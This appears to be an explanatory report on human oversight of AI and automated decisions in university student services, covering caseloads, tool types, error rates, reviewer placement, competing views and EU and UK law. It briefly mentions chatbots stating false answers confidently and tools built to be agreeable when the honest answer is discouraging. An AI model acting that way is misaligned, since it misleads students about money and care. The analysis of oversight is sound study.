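# Human oversight of consequential decisions in AI-supported student services

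## Student services, the decisions in them and the AI tools they use

Student services are the university offices that help people enrol, pay for their studies and finish them. They include academic advising, financial aid, mental-health support and disability support. Staff in these offices decide whether a student gets a grant, how soon a student in distress sees a counsellor, and whether a disabled student gets extra time in an examination. Universities now give part of the work to software, using chatbots to answer questions, statistical models to estimate who may drop out, and automated checks to pick out applications for a closer look. Human oversight means all the arrangements that let people monitor, correct and stop an AI system. Human review is a narrower term, meaning that one person examines one case and has the power to change its outcome.

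### The four services and their workloads

Academic advisers help students choose courses, meet degree requirements and recover from a bad term. Some advisers only advise, while others are graduate students or faculty members who also teach and do research, according to *Academic Advising Resources*, published by NACADA, the US advisers' association. *Caseload Alignment for Holistic Advising and Student Success* (Newkirk-Kotfila, 2026) gives average caseloads of 286 students per adviser at US public four-year institutions and 319 at public two-year colleges. Newkirk-Kotfila points out that it is hard to give individual support in 15-minute meetings months apart.

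Financial aid offices in the United States work from the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA), which students use to apply for federal grants and loans. The offices are small, with a median of four people in the three main roles at the 956 institutions where Fuesting and Etier (2024), in *The Higher Education Financial Aid Workforce*, counted staff in November 2022. Counsellors both explain the forms to families and make award decisions, and 43% had held their post for under two years. A current national caseload is harder to give, because the aid administrators' association, NASFAA, collects staffing numbers separately from its survey of workload. In NASFAA's *2025 Administrative Burden Survey Report* (2025), 91% of respondents thought that the time and resources they spent on each application had risen over five years.

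Counselling centres employ clinicians, some of them trainees, and often refer students to outside care. The Center for Collegiate Mental Health's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) reports an average load of 93 clients a year per standardised full-time counsellor across 676 centres, with a range from 15 to 314. The calculation uses the number of students who attended at least one appointment and the clinical hours available in a typical busy week. It therefore leaves out students who never come in, who would be included in an adviser's caseload.

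Disability offices decide on accommodations, the changes that give disabled students equal access to study (British law calls them reasonable adjustments). The Universities of Wisconsin's *Services for Students with Disabilities 2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) puts the average caseload of an access coordinator at the state's public universities at 467 students in 2024–25, up from 310 five years earlier. Campus averages ranged from 237 to 862. Caseloads in Britain have also been high for some time. Wonkhe's *Disability staff are overwhelmed and exhausted* cites an older survey, with 103 responses, that found averages of up to 583 students per adviser.

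The shortage is uneven even within one campus. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS, 2026) compared its staffing with benchmarks it had compiled itself. It has 420 students per academic adviser, 566 per financial aid staff member and about 300 per accessibility coordinator, all worse than the benchmarks. Its mental-health service, with the equivalent of 7.83 full-time staff, is within the recommended range.

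Demand for student services exceeds the staff hours available for several reasons. More students are asking for help. In Wisconsin, the number registered with disability offices grew by 65% in five years, while the offices' staff grew by 26%. Money is also short. *Career Readiness and Financial Pressures at the Forefront of Student Support* (2025), by Tyton Partners, a consultancy that surveys US advising each year, found that staff shortages had led more than 70% of large and public institutions to raise advisers' caseloads. Inside Higher Ed reports that staff left 12% of non-trainee clinical posts at counselling centres in a year, most often over pay. After job cuts at the US Department of Education, aid offices at over 500 institutions told NASFAA of more confused students and more enquiries. Students' use of AI also adds a little work. In a survey covered by Times Higher Education's *Students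 using AI to write financial aid appeals* (2026), aid administrators complained that vague AI-written appeals cause extra rounds of correspondence.

When aid offices are under strain, service to students seems to suffer. NASFAA concludes that institutions in this position put legal compliance first. When respondents named their five greatest needs, 55% chose more automation and 48% chose more compliance staff. Much of AI's appeal in these offices comes from the shortage of staff time, which also affects oversight because any review of the software's work has to come out of the same hours.

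### Consequential decisions, made openly or by default

A consequential decision is a decision, or a step that works as one, that materially changes a student's money, care, access to study or standing. In the obvious cases, an aid officer turns down an appeal, a coordinator refuses an accommodation, or a dean requires a student to take leave. Someone signs a letter, so the student knows whom to challenge. "A step that works as one" covers a larger and less visible group of cases, in which an outcome follows from a default and no member of staff has chosen it.

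The order of a queue can affect a student's care. At UCCS, the team that handles welfare concerns received 1,552 referrals in a year. It uses triage, which means sorting people by urgency and the kind of help they need. In a mild case, staff make several attempts to contact the student over about 11 working days. In a critical case, they continue outreach until they know the student is safe. The label on a case therefore largely determines how long the student waits. If software assigns that label, or only sorts the list that staff work through from the top, placing a student near the bottom is a decision about care, even though nobody has refused the student help.

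Staff capacity can also limit the care students receive, even where no software is involved. The Center for Collegiate Mental Health found that counselling centres with high annual caseloads gave students fewer appointments, spaced further apart, and that those students improved less. This was also true of students with recent serious suicidal thoughts, whom universities say they prioritise. The centres differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that even when people make the decisions, the care a student receives does not depend only on a professional's assessment of need.

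Escalation is the transfer of a case from software to a member of staff, and a case that is never escalated is even harder to spot. Suppose a student asks a chatbot how to delay a tuition payment and adds that she has stopped buying food. The chatbot correctly explains the payment plan, the conversation ends, and the log records an answered question. This is plausible, since about a quarter of the students in the Center for Collegiate Mental Health's sample reported great difficulty paying for food, housing, transport, medical care or study materials. If the chatbot had escalated her case, a member of staff could have decided what she needed. Because it didn't, there is no decision on file to review.

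The kind of tool is a poor guide to whether a decision is consequential. For example, a chatbot might tell a student that a grant form is due on the 15th when the deadline is the 1st. He files on the 10th, and the aid system rejects the form as late. Anyone who audits the rejection will find that it followed the rules. He lost the grant because of the chatbot's answer, which the university probably classes as general information. If the same chatbot had given him a wrong opening time for the library, it would not have mattered.

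A default, which someone chooses once for everybody, can also help students. Most Wisconsin disability offices send accommodation letters to instructors each semester when a student asks for them. According to the Universities of Wisconsin report, the Oshkosh campus renews the letters automatically for every registered student who does not opt out. Students there keep their support even if they forget to act, which they would not under the usual procedure. However, Oshkosh may also tell an instructor about a need that the student would have kept private.

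Kathrani (2026), in *The student journey and AI*, argues that a recommendation starts to function like a decision once people act on it at scale. His example is a system that suggests fewer demanding modules to students whom it expects to struggle. Each student can ignore the suggestion, and retention may well improve, but the group as a whole ends up with a narrower education. Kathrani reasons from the system's design and offers no measurements. On his argument, a university would have to measure how often students and staff depart from the system's suggestions.

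### Five kinds of tool

Vendors apply the term "AI" freely to products with little in common, so it helps to ask what information a tool takes in and what it produces.

A fixed rule reads fields from a record and returns the result its author set for that combination. For example, a rule may block registration when a student's unpaid balance passes a limit, or send a reminder when an instructor has not answered a request. Some Wisconsin disability offices use such reminders, and the Universities of Wisconsin report adds that staff still have to follow each case and use their judgment. Many people would not call such rules AI, but they matter to oversight because they often carry out what another tool has started, as with the late grant form. When a rule gives a wrong result, either the data were wrong or its author did not foresee the case, and staff can usually find out which.

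A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely an outcome, such as withdrawal, self-harm or fraud, is for one student. To build the model, analysts take the records of past students whose outcomes they know and fit it to the grades, attendance, log-ins or unpaid bills that went with each outcome. The model then takes the same data about a current student and returns a number, such as 0.35. Staff can do little with the number alone, so somebody picks a threshold, and every student above it gets a flag. Crittenden's *Onramps to AI for higher ed* lists flags for students who need academic help or are struggling to settle in among the uses of AI open to universities. A flagged student may have a sick parent or a broken laptop, but the score doesn't show the cause or what would help.

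Chatbots, such as those at the University of Hawaii, take questions in ordinary language. A scripted chatbot matches each question to a topic on a list and returns the answer that staff wrote for that topic. It can choose the wrong topic, or the answer can be out of date, but staff can read every answer it can give before any student does.

That is impossible with a generative chatbot, which runs on a large language model, a program that composes text piece by piece from patterns in its training text. The model takes in the question, the conversation so far and often passages that the software has looked up on the university's own pages, and it generates new text in response. Such a chatbot can respond to questions that nobody anticipated, including rambling and badly spelled ones that a script cannot handle. It can also state a false answer as confidently as a true one, and it may give different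 advice to two students with the same problem.

An agent is given a request or goal and access to the university's systems, and it acts on them, for example by dropping a course, closing a case, changing an address or sending a form. Unlike a chatbot, it has permission to alter records. A tool's name is not a reliable guide to whether it has this permission. Penn State's *New case management solution provides coordinated support for students, families* (2026) describes the university's new tool as "agentic AI", but the uses it lists are finding information, summarising cases and speeding up responses. A summary can mislead its reader, but a changed record takes effect even if nobody reads it, and other systems then act on it.

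Student services combine these tools. For example, a score puts a student on a list, a generative chatbot writes to everyone on the list, and a rule closes the case after two weeks without a reply. Staff were slow to adopt the newer tools. Tyton Partners found in 2025 that 10% of frontline staff used generative AI for their work and 3% used the AI features in their advising software. Those figures cover only what staff choose to use, and a university can give every student access to a chatbot without involving any adviser.

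### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a case that was wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a case that should have been flagged but was not. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly. The invented numbers below describe 1,000 students, 50 of whom will withdraw, and a model that flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

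| | Will withdraw | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 40 ÷ 135, or about 30%, so if an adviser rings everyone on the list, about seven in ten calls will go to students who were going to stay. The model classifies 895 of the 1,000 students correctly, so a vendor could fairly advertise it as 89.5% accurate, although a model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate.

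Much depends on how common the outcome is. If *p* is the share of students who will withdraw, *s* the share of those whom the model catches, and *f* the share of the others whom it flags by mistake, then

positive predictive value = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose *s* stays at 80% and *f* at 10%, but the outcome affects only 5 students in 1,000, as a rare emergency might. The model then correctly flags 4 students and wrongly flags about 100, so the positive predictive value drops to about 4%. Raising the threshold would shorten the list, but the model would miss more cases.

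Which error is worse depends on the service. An unnecessary call from an adviser takes a few minutes. A wrong fraud flag can hold up the money a student needs for rent, and a missed suicide risk can end in a student's death. Crittenden also mentions purported detectors of AI-written coursework, where many false positives mean that many honest students are accused.

Counting the errors afterwards is harder than it looks from the table. If an adviser rings a flagged student and the call persuades her to stay, she appears in the data as a false positive. A university that wants accurate figures has to compare flagged students who got help with similar ones who did not, and it may reasonably hesitate to withhold help.

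### Where a person comes in

Universities can place a person at four points, and each placement leaves a different part of the work out of sight.

In the arrangement that changes least, a person decides with AI help. An adviser reads a score or a summary, talks to the student and makes up her own mind. She sees what the summary left out only if she opens the full file, and if the software also chose which students reached her, the ten false negatives in the table were not among them. The AI output may also have shifted her judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when other available information shows it is wrong, and researchers have tested for it in experiments.

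An arrangement that looks stricter requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect and lets them override it with a different outcome. A counsellor might check every draft reply, or an aid officer every proposed award. The approver sees everything the system produces but not what it omits, such as a phone call that a student needed instead of a written reply. Checking every output also takes a lot of time. The enrolment centre at Penn State receives more than 285,000 enquiries a year. Spending one minute checking each reply would take 4,750 hours, the working year of two or three full-time staff, and a minute is too short to open a student's file and compare it with the draft.

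Under monitoring, the software acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong. The person might follow a dashboard, read a sample of conversations or respond to alarms. Monitoring suits high volumes and can reveal a fault that no single case would show, such as a sudden fall in escalations after an update, but it misses single errors that look normal. The wrong grant deadline would appear on a dashboard as one more conversation closed promptly, and other students might have had the same answer before a sample caught it.

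Finally, a person may review a decision only on appeal, so the system's outcome stands unless the student objects. Staff then spend their time on contested cases, and students can provide facts that are not in any database. But the reviewer never hears from students who did not know about the decision or their right to challenge it, or who were too ill or too busy to try. Low awareness is a real constraint, since Tyton Partners found that fewer than half of students knew about academic advising, which nearly every institution offers. Appeals also rarely reveal errors in a student's favour. Few appeals may mean that the system is accurate, or that the students it failed never found out how to appeal.

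## Three views on which decisions people should make

People who work on AI in student services disagree about which consequential decisions staff should make themselves. Some would let software decide ordinary cases and send staff the exceptions (the exceptions view). Others would have software prepare each case and a person decide it (the human-decision view). A third group doubts that human review prevents many errors and wants evidence that a tool works before any office uses it (the proof-first view). Some people combine these views. Kathrani, for instance, would automate routine enquiries but have people make any decision that changes a student's options.

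### Software for ordinary cases, staff for the exceptions

Government bodies that pay student aid have run this arrangement for years. The Student Loans Company's *Advanced Learning Loans Assessment Rules* describes how the British agency handles loans for further education tuition. The agency receives about 65,000 applications in an average year. A rules engine checks each one against government policy and, in a typical case, approves the loan and sets the amount without human involvement. If evidence is missing or inadequate, the case goes to a trained officer. The engine also refuses applicants who fail an eligibility rule, such as an age limit.

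In the same document, the agency argues that it could not process its applications by hand quickly, consistently or at a reasonable cost, and that automation lets staff give "more care and attention to individual customers with specific needs". The Student Loans Company's *SLC Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2026) reports a total of around two million applications a year across all its schemes.

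Delay harms students, as a parent describes in eCampus News. Shortly before their son's first year, the family found only part of his federal loan in his account. The aid office took neither phone calls nor visits, so they had to wait in a Zoom queue. The parent wrote that the situation "cried out for an automated solution". Smith (2026), an aid administrator, makes a similar case in *Designing AI Systems for Financial Aid*. Some FAFSA applicants have to confirm or correct their details on standard forms, a step known as verification. Smith proposes using a language model to extract the data from those forms for the university's records system, so that families could decide earlier whether to enrol. He also expects fewer errors, but gives no measurements.

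A second reason is that two officers can reach different results on the same facts, and the student doesn't know which of them got the file. StudyLink, New Zealand's student aid agency, says in *Automated decision making* that it can process tasks "faster and more consistently" when they need no staff discretion. Smith points out that staff often award small donor-funded scholarships by hand and rarely check the results for bias, which software could do. This supports using software to audit decisions, but people could still make the awards.

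Students also need help when offices are closed. Kathrani expects round-the-clock triage to shorten waits and leave staff more time for complex cases. Times Higher Education's *AI should support student services, not impersonate them* makes a narrower case for generative AI outside business hours. Its examples are low-risk tasks, such as booking an appointment or helping a student practise explaining a problem before seeing an adviser. It also warns that students may start to treat the system as a substitute for human connection.

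University presidents have heard a more ambitious version from Ruben Harris, who predicts in Presidents Forum's *AI Agents Are Becoming Every Student’s Digital Guide* (2026) that every student will have an AI agent from first enquiry to life after graduation. The agent would handle routine contact and pass the student to the right member of staff when necessary. Harris has an interest in the prediction, as he is chief executive of Outrival, which sells such agents. He concedes that small colleges don't need his product because they have enough people to serve every student personally. By his own account, the case for agents depends on having too few staff for the number of students.

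NASFAA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Financial Aid Office* (2026) suggests dividing work between AI and people by task. Checking whether a file is complete is repetitive and suits AI. Resolving conflicting information follows clear rules but produces unusual cases, so a person has to evaluate the output. Looking for outliers in large amounts of data also suits AI, with people reviewing what it finds.

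The government agencies set stricter limits than Smith or Harris. Norway's aid agency, Lånekassen, explains in *How is automatic processing of applications carried out?* that a rule engine decides most applications and refuses some of them. When the engine cannot decide, it puts the case in an officer's queue with a note of the reason. Lånekassen does not use AI to decide applications, citing the risks of discrimination and abuse of authority. The Student Loans Company also stresses that its engine is not an AI tool. Finland's social insurance agency, Kela, automates decisions only when the issues are "completely indisputable", and it does not use machine learning to make them. The agencies' record supports automating fixed rules, whose errors staff can usually trace, but provides little evidence about letting a language model or a risk score settle a case.

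Even fixed rules can lead to serious mistakes. Kela automatically cancels the aid of students who do not answer a request for information about their academic progress, but a missing answer does not show whether a student has given up her course or is in hospital. Some of Kela's student aid decisions also begin as automatic proposals and become final unless the student asks for a review. At the Student Loans Company, ordinary applicants get an immediate assessment. An applicant who is wrongly refused because the rules did not fit her case can appeal to an officer, but an appeal takes more than 40 days on average.

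### Software prepares, a person decides

US aid administrators make the most detailed case for keeping decisions with people. NASFAA (2026) held six listening sessions with its members in March 2026. In all of them, participants said AI should not make or substantially drive decisions that call for professional judgment. Professional judgment is the power US law gives an aid administrator to adjust a student's aid calculation case by case. Participants applied the same limit to appeals by students who have lost aid because of poor academic progress.

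One participant distinguished the "science" of aid work from its "art", and others took up the idea. The science includes calculations and document processing, which AI can help with, though somebody still has to check the result. The art includes "hearing the unasked questions". For example, a student who asks about funding for a term abroad may not know that taking fewer courses there could reduce her aid. In the participants' experience, an experienced administrator knows what she should have asked, but a chatbot just answers her question. Participants also worried that a tool built to be agreeable would do badly when the honest answer is discouraging. They offered the distinction as a working intuition and admitted that the line is not always clear.

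The obvious reason to involve a person is that some families have unusual circumstances that a rule's author cannot foresee. The parent in eCampus News makes this argument too, despite frustration with the Zoom queue. Software might notice that a student is missing class or skipping meals, but only another person can find out why. A student who seems unmotivated may lack food or housing.

Another reason is accountability. When a decision goes wrong, the student needs someone who can explain it and has the authority to change it. Kathrani would require each key decision to have a named owner and a record of the reasons for it. New America's *FAFSA and Student Loan Help Is No Place for AI* objects to AI advice on loans partly because an office can find and correct a staff member's error. In its Student AI Bill of Rights, published in April 2026, the US advocacy group National Student Legal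 Defense Network says automated systems should not be the "final arbiter" of high-stakes decisions, including those about academic standing and financial stability.

Finally, a student may have a claim to be heard even when hearing her would not change the result. Kathrani has in mind a first serious academic setback, a complaint about fairness, or a decision to pause study. A student then often needs to feel that someone has understood her situation and will take responsibility for what happens next. A refusal from an officer who has listened to her might meet that need, but a refusal from a rules engine doesn't, even if it is correct.

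Guidance from the University of Maryland, Baltimore shows how a university might divide the work:

| Service | AI might | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Organise an outreach plan by week and audience | Which students need personal contact, and which messages could feel punitive |
| Financial aid | Draft answers to common questions about delays and deadlines | Which answers need official checking, and which students need referral to a person |
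| Disability services | Plan a review of course materials | Which barriers affect students most, and which need fixing at once |

In every row, AI produces a draft or plan that a person can read in full. The guidance helps less with tools that assess individual students. A risk score, for example, already implies which students need personal contact before the adviser has considered the question.

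Staff support for this view deserves somewhat less weight because their own work is at stake. eCampus News (2025) reports that academic advisers doubted AI could provide their social and emotional guidance, and that admissions staff trusted colleagues' judgment more than an algorithm's. Professional pride accounted for part of their resistance. Staff may still be right about what a person notices, but their confidence does not show that people judge cases more accurately than software.

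### A tool must be shown to work

Ben Green (2021) questions whether human oversight protects anyone. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from its output, and others require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

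He objects on empirical grounds that people are mostly unable to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, as these policies require. He also argues that the policies can make matters worse. If an agency can point to a human reviewer, a faulty or controversial tool looks safe enough to adopt. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer and avoid responsibility for their own choices. A weak safeguard can therefore be worse than openly having none, since the agency might not have bought the tool without it. A right to ask for human review afterwards does not solve the problem, because the person who was harmed must still discover the error and pursue it.

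Green would replace this with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public must then have a chance to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency adopts the algorithm. Green argues that policymakers should stop presenting human involvement as an "antidote to algorithmic harms", as quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021). He does not call for a ban on algorithms or an end to human oversight. He has kept to this position. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes his remark that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

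The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* raises a similar concern about student services. It describes a hypothetical system that takes a student's message, assigns a category and priority, drafts a reply and suggests which service should respond. A member of staff sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer. In the post's words, "The decision has been framed before the reviewer begins." With dozens of cases waiting, approval is the quickest way through the queue, especially if a rejection needs a written justification. The summary may also omit the detail that would have changed the reviewer's mind.

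Even so, the post answers the question in its title with "In some settings, yes." A reviewer can be a real safeguard if she has the original information, enough time, and the power to stop or reverse an action. The post also warns against making staff approve hundreds of low-risk outputs, because this adds work and makes careful scrutiny less likely. The University of Kent post is therefore more hopeful about reviewers than Green is. It calls for universities to design the review properly, whereas Green wants evidence that the design works.

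Few universities seem close to meeting either demand. When NASFAA reviewed AI policies from 43 institutions, 77% of the formal ones required human oversight, but they typically stated it as a general principle without specifying what a review involves. None gave guidance on using AI in professional judgment. This looks much like the pattern Green describes in government. *No on Republicans’ Bills to Delay Access to Federal Student Aid*, from Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee, makes a similar demand for evidence. It opposes writing new FAFSA fraud screening into law before anyone has evaluated it.

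The proof-first view has two difficulties of its own. First, Green writes about government agencies, which answer to voters. A public university might put a tool to its governing board in open session, but it is less clear who could give democratic approval at a private one. Second, withholding a tool also has drawbacks. Students already wait for overstretched staff, and universities have rarely had to prove that the manual process works. A fair test would have to compare the tool with the office as it works now, including its delays and mistakes.

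Harris also recommends piloting a tool for 30 to 90 days, with clear measures, before adopting it widely. But he would ideally choose a use that makes the university money, such as enrolment or debt collection. A pilot like that could do well on its measures without showing whether students got the right help.

### One appeal under the three views

Dana is an invented student whose mother lost her job in March. Dana's FAFSA still shows her mother's old earnings, so she writes to ask the aid office for more money and attaches the employer's notice. Most of the two-page letter is about rent and tuition. Near the end she writes that she feels hopeless and doesn't see why she should keep going.

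Her request for money is familiar. Federal Student Aid's *Special Cases*, part of the US government's guidance to aid offices, lists job loss among the "special circumstances" that can justify adjusting a student's aid calculation. The sentence about hopelessness is also plausible. NASFAA's members told the association that appeals routinely include medical diagnoses and mental-health histories, and none of the institutional policies it reviewed covered such documents in work involving AI.

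On the exceptions view, software receives the appeal first and checks that the form is complete and the notice is attached. By Kela's standard, the case would then go to an officer because the family's new needs are open to dispute. If the law allowed it, a bolder office might instead write a rule that removes the lost wages and recalculates the award. Dana could then get her money the same day, but perhaps nobody would read her letter. Software that checks only for documents would miss the sentence about hopelessness. The office could add a search for signs of distress, which would work even at midnight and alert a counsellor long before an officer reached the file. But it would also flag letters in which "hopeless" describes a bank balance, so someone would have to sort the alerts.

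Under the human-decision view, an officer receives the appeal with a summary saying that Dana's mother was laid off in March, that the notice is attached, and that Dana is asking for a reassessment. The officer decides the amount and signs the letter. If she reads the original appeal, or rings Dana to ask about a missing figure, she has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong. If she works from the summary, she may make a sound decision about the money and never learn what else Dana wrote. The appeal may also have waited three weeks before she opened it. She isn't a clinician, so even if she sees the sentence, she may not know whom to call.

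Under the proof-first view, the office would test the summaries before relying on them. Suppose staff read 500 old appeals in full and find 10 that mention despair, and the software's summaries include it in 9 of those 10. With only 10 letters, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%, so the office would need more letters, perhaps from other universities, to know whether the tool is safe. It should also check how many of the 10 letters its own officers acted on at the time. If they acted on only 5, the tool might deserve a supervised trial despite the uncertainty. Until the test is finished, an officer reads and decides Dana's appeal at the old speed, and may miss the same sentence through tiredness or haste.

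All three arrangements need someone to be responsible for passing worrying letters from the aid office to the counselling centre. Otherwise, Dana may get the right award but no other help.

### The points in dispute

The law may limit a university's choice among these views. The Student AI Bill of Rights is a set of demands and Green's two stages are a proposal, but the law already gives the power of professional judgment to a person. Other laws may also restrict what software can decide alone, and whether a brief human approval satisfies those laws is a separate question.

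Reviewers' ability to catch errors matters to all three views. The human-decision view relies on it in every case. The exceptions view relies on it for the hardest cases, and also needs software that can recognise an exception. Green's argument would be much weaker if reviewers reliably corrected mistakes, and researchers have run experiments to test whether they do.

There is also disagreement about whether the time automation saves goes to students. Kela says that it can move the resources it saves into advice and support. A university could just as well raise caseloads. A column in UPCEA's *Online* relays a scenario from Google's Gemini model in which an adviser looks after 500 students instead of 150, because an AI assistant handles 90% of the administration. Even if the assistant cut the administration for each student by 90%, each student would get less of the adviser's remaining time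 than before, unless administration had previously taken up more than about 78% of the adviser's hours.

The camps also differ on whether ranking cases counts as making a decision. NASFAA's task force lists triggering alerts for special cases among the jobs that suit AI, and so treats sorting as preparation for a decision. The Kent post says that choosing which cases staff see first may influence the outcome, and Kathrani thinks a recommendation can become a decision in practice.

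The remaining dispute is whether a decision can be separated from the conversation behind it. Supporters of the exceptions view assume that it can, so that software grants the money and staff have more time for students who need to talk. NASFAA's members doubt this, because an office often learns of a student's other troubles through a question about aid. Dana wrote her letter to ask for money, and she might not have written it if a web form had settled her request in five minutes.

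## What the law requires of a human decision-maker

The law on how Dana's aid office can handle her appeal depends on the country where she studies. In the European Union, software could not decide the appeal alone unless a specific legal exception applied. In Britain, it usually could, as long as Dana could then ask a person to review the result, but her remarks about feeling hopeless might change that. In the United States, no general federal law gives her a right to a human decision-maker, though Colorado is about to give some students a right to human review after a decision is made.

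### European Union: when a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing a student a grant would normally qualify, but a reminder to see an adviser would not. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the student, authorised by legislation, or made with the student's explicit consent. When a university relies on contract or consent, the student can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data. Public aid agencies can use the exception for decisions authorised by legislation, so Article 22 can permit the kind of automation that Kela and Lånekassen run.

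In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities said that a decision can still be "solely" automated even if someone clicks "approve" on every case. They said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who signs Dana's letter after reading only a summary may not meet this standard.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a score can itself be the automated decision. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use its scores when they decide on loans. The Court held that calculating the score falls under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It noted that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article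 22 GDPR*). According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court reasoned that if the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, companies could get around Article 22 and leave a gap in the customer's protection. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it first.

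The same test could apply to a university's risk score. Suppose an outside company scores applicants to a hardship fund, the score points to refusing 100 of them, and staff refuse 96. That looks very much like "almost all cases", even though an officer signed every letter. A score that predicts withdrawal is different if it only prompts an adviser to ring the student, because a phone call has no significant effect. If the university used the same score to decide who gets a retention grant, Article 22 could apply.

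The Court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement does not prove that staff rely on the score. Staff who refuse 96 of the 100 applicants may have spotted 4 of the 5 who deserved a grant, or only 4 of 30, in which case the review is close to worthless. To find out which, the university would need somebody to read a sample of the refused files without seeing the score.

It is also unclear how far SCHUFA applies when a university calculates the score itself. The Court was worried about a gap that arises when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it, but here a single organisation does both. Whether Article 22 applies would then depend on whether the officer's own contribution is real enough for the decision not to be "solely" automated. Still, it would be odd if a university could escape Article 22 by building in-house the same model it could have bought.

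When Article 22 applies, the student can also ask how the system reached its result. The Court addressed this in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The explanation must let the person "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the organisation must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used. If the organisation claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it must take that claim to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

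The Court suggested that an organisation might say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over a formula would not be enough. A refused student might learn, for example, that her score was calculated as if she lived with her parents, and that she would have passed the threshold otherwise. She could then correct the record. A university that buys a score should therefore make sure its vendor can supply this kind of explanation.

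### The AI Act: which student services are high-risk

The EU's AI Act addresses human oversight through how a system is designed and used. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed by intended use in Annex III. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in education is on the list. Point 3 of the annex covers systems that decide admission or placement, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Point 5 includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services.

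Student services fit these categories badly. An advising score that staff use only to decide which students to call probably falls outside point 3. Kathrani's example of a system that steers weaker students towards easier modules is more likely to fall within it, since the system may use an evaluation of learning to direct what a student studies next. A chatbot that answers questions about deadlines falls outside it.

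A public agency that used machine learning to decide on means-tested student grants might fall under point 5, but it is unclear whether such grants count as "essential". The Act's preamble gives social security and housing assistance as examples and does not mention student grants. A hardship payment seems more likely to qualify than a merit scholarship. A rules engine like Lånekassen's is probably not covered, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Its decisions can still count as automated decisions under the GDPR.

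It is also unclear whether AI tools used in counselling and disability services are high-risk. Point 5 covers the triage of patients for emergency care, which does not describe an ordinary waiting list for counselling. However, a public university that used AI to decide who was eligible for treatment might be covered. The Act separately bans emotion recognition in education. Annex III does not mention accommodations, so a tool that recommends extra examination time would be high-risk only if a regulator read one of the broader categories generously. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification. The final version may settle some of these cases.

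Providers of listed systems can sometimes avoid the high-risk label by showing that the system does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. A risk score for an individual student is a form of profiling, so if its use is on the list, the provider cannot avoid the label by calling the score "preparatory".

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the university, as the user, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell students that it is using the system on them.

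Article 27 requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. The assessment must describe the planned human oversight and how people can complain. This requirement resembles the first stage of Green's proposal, except that the university does not have to show that the oversight works or get public approval. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affects them. Unlike GDPR Article 22, it can apply even when a person made the final decision.

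Universities do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. According to Lewis Silkin, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 probably has little to apply to before then, because it depends on the high-risk classification. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay does not cover providers' duty to make clear that a chatbot is a machine.

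### United Kingdom: "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation may let software make most significant decisions alone if it provides four safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

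This suits the Student Loans Company's rules engine, but the Act sets no deadline for human intervention, so a student who wins an appeal there may already have missed a rent payment.

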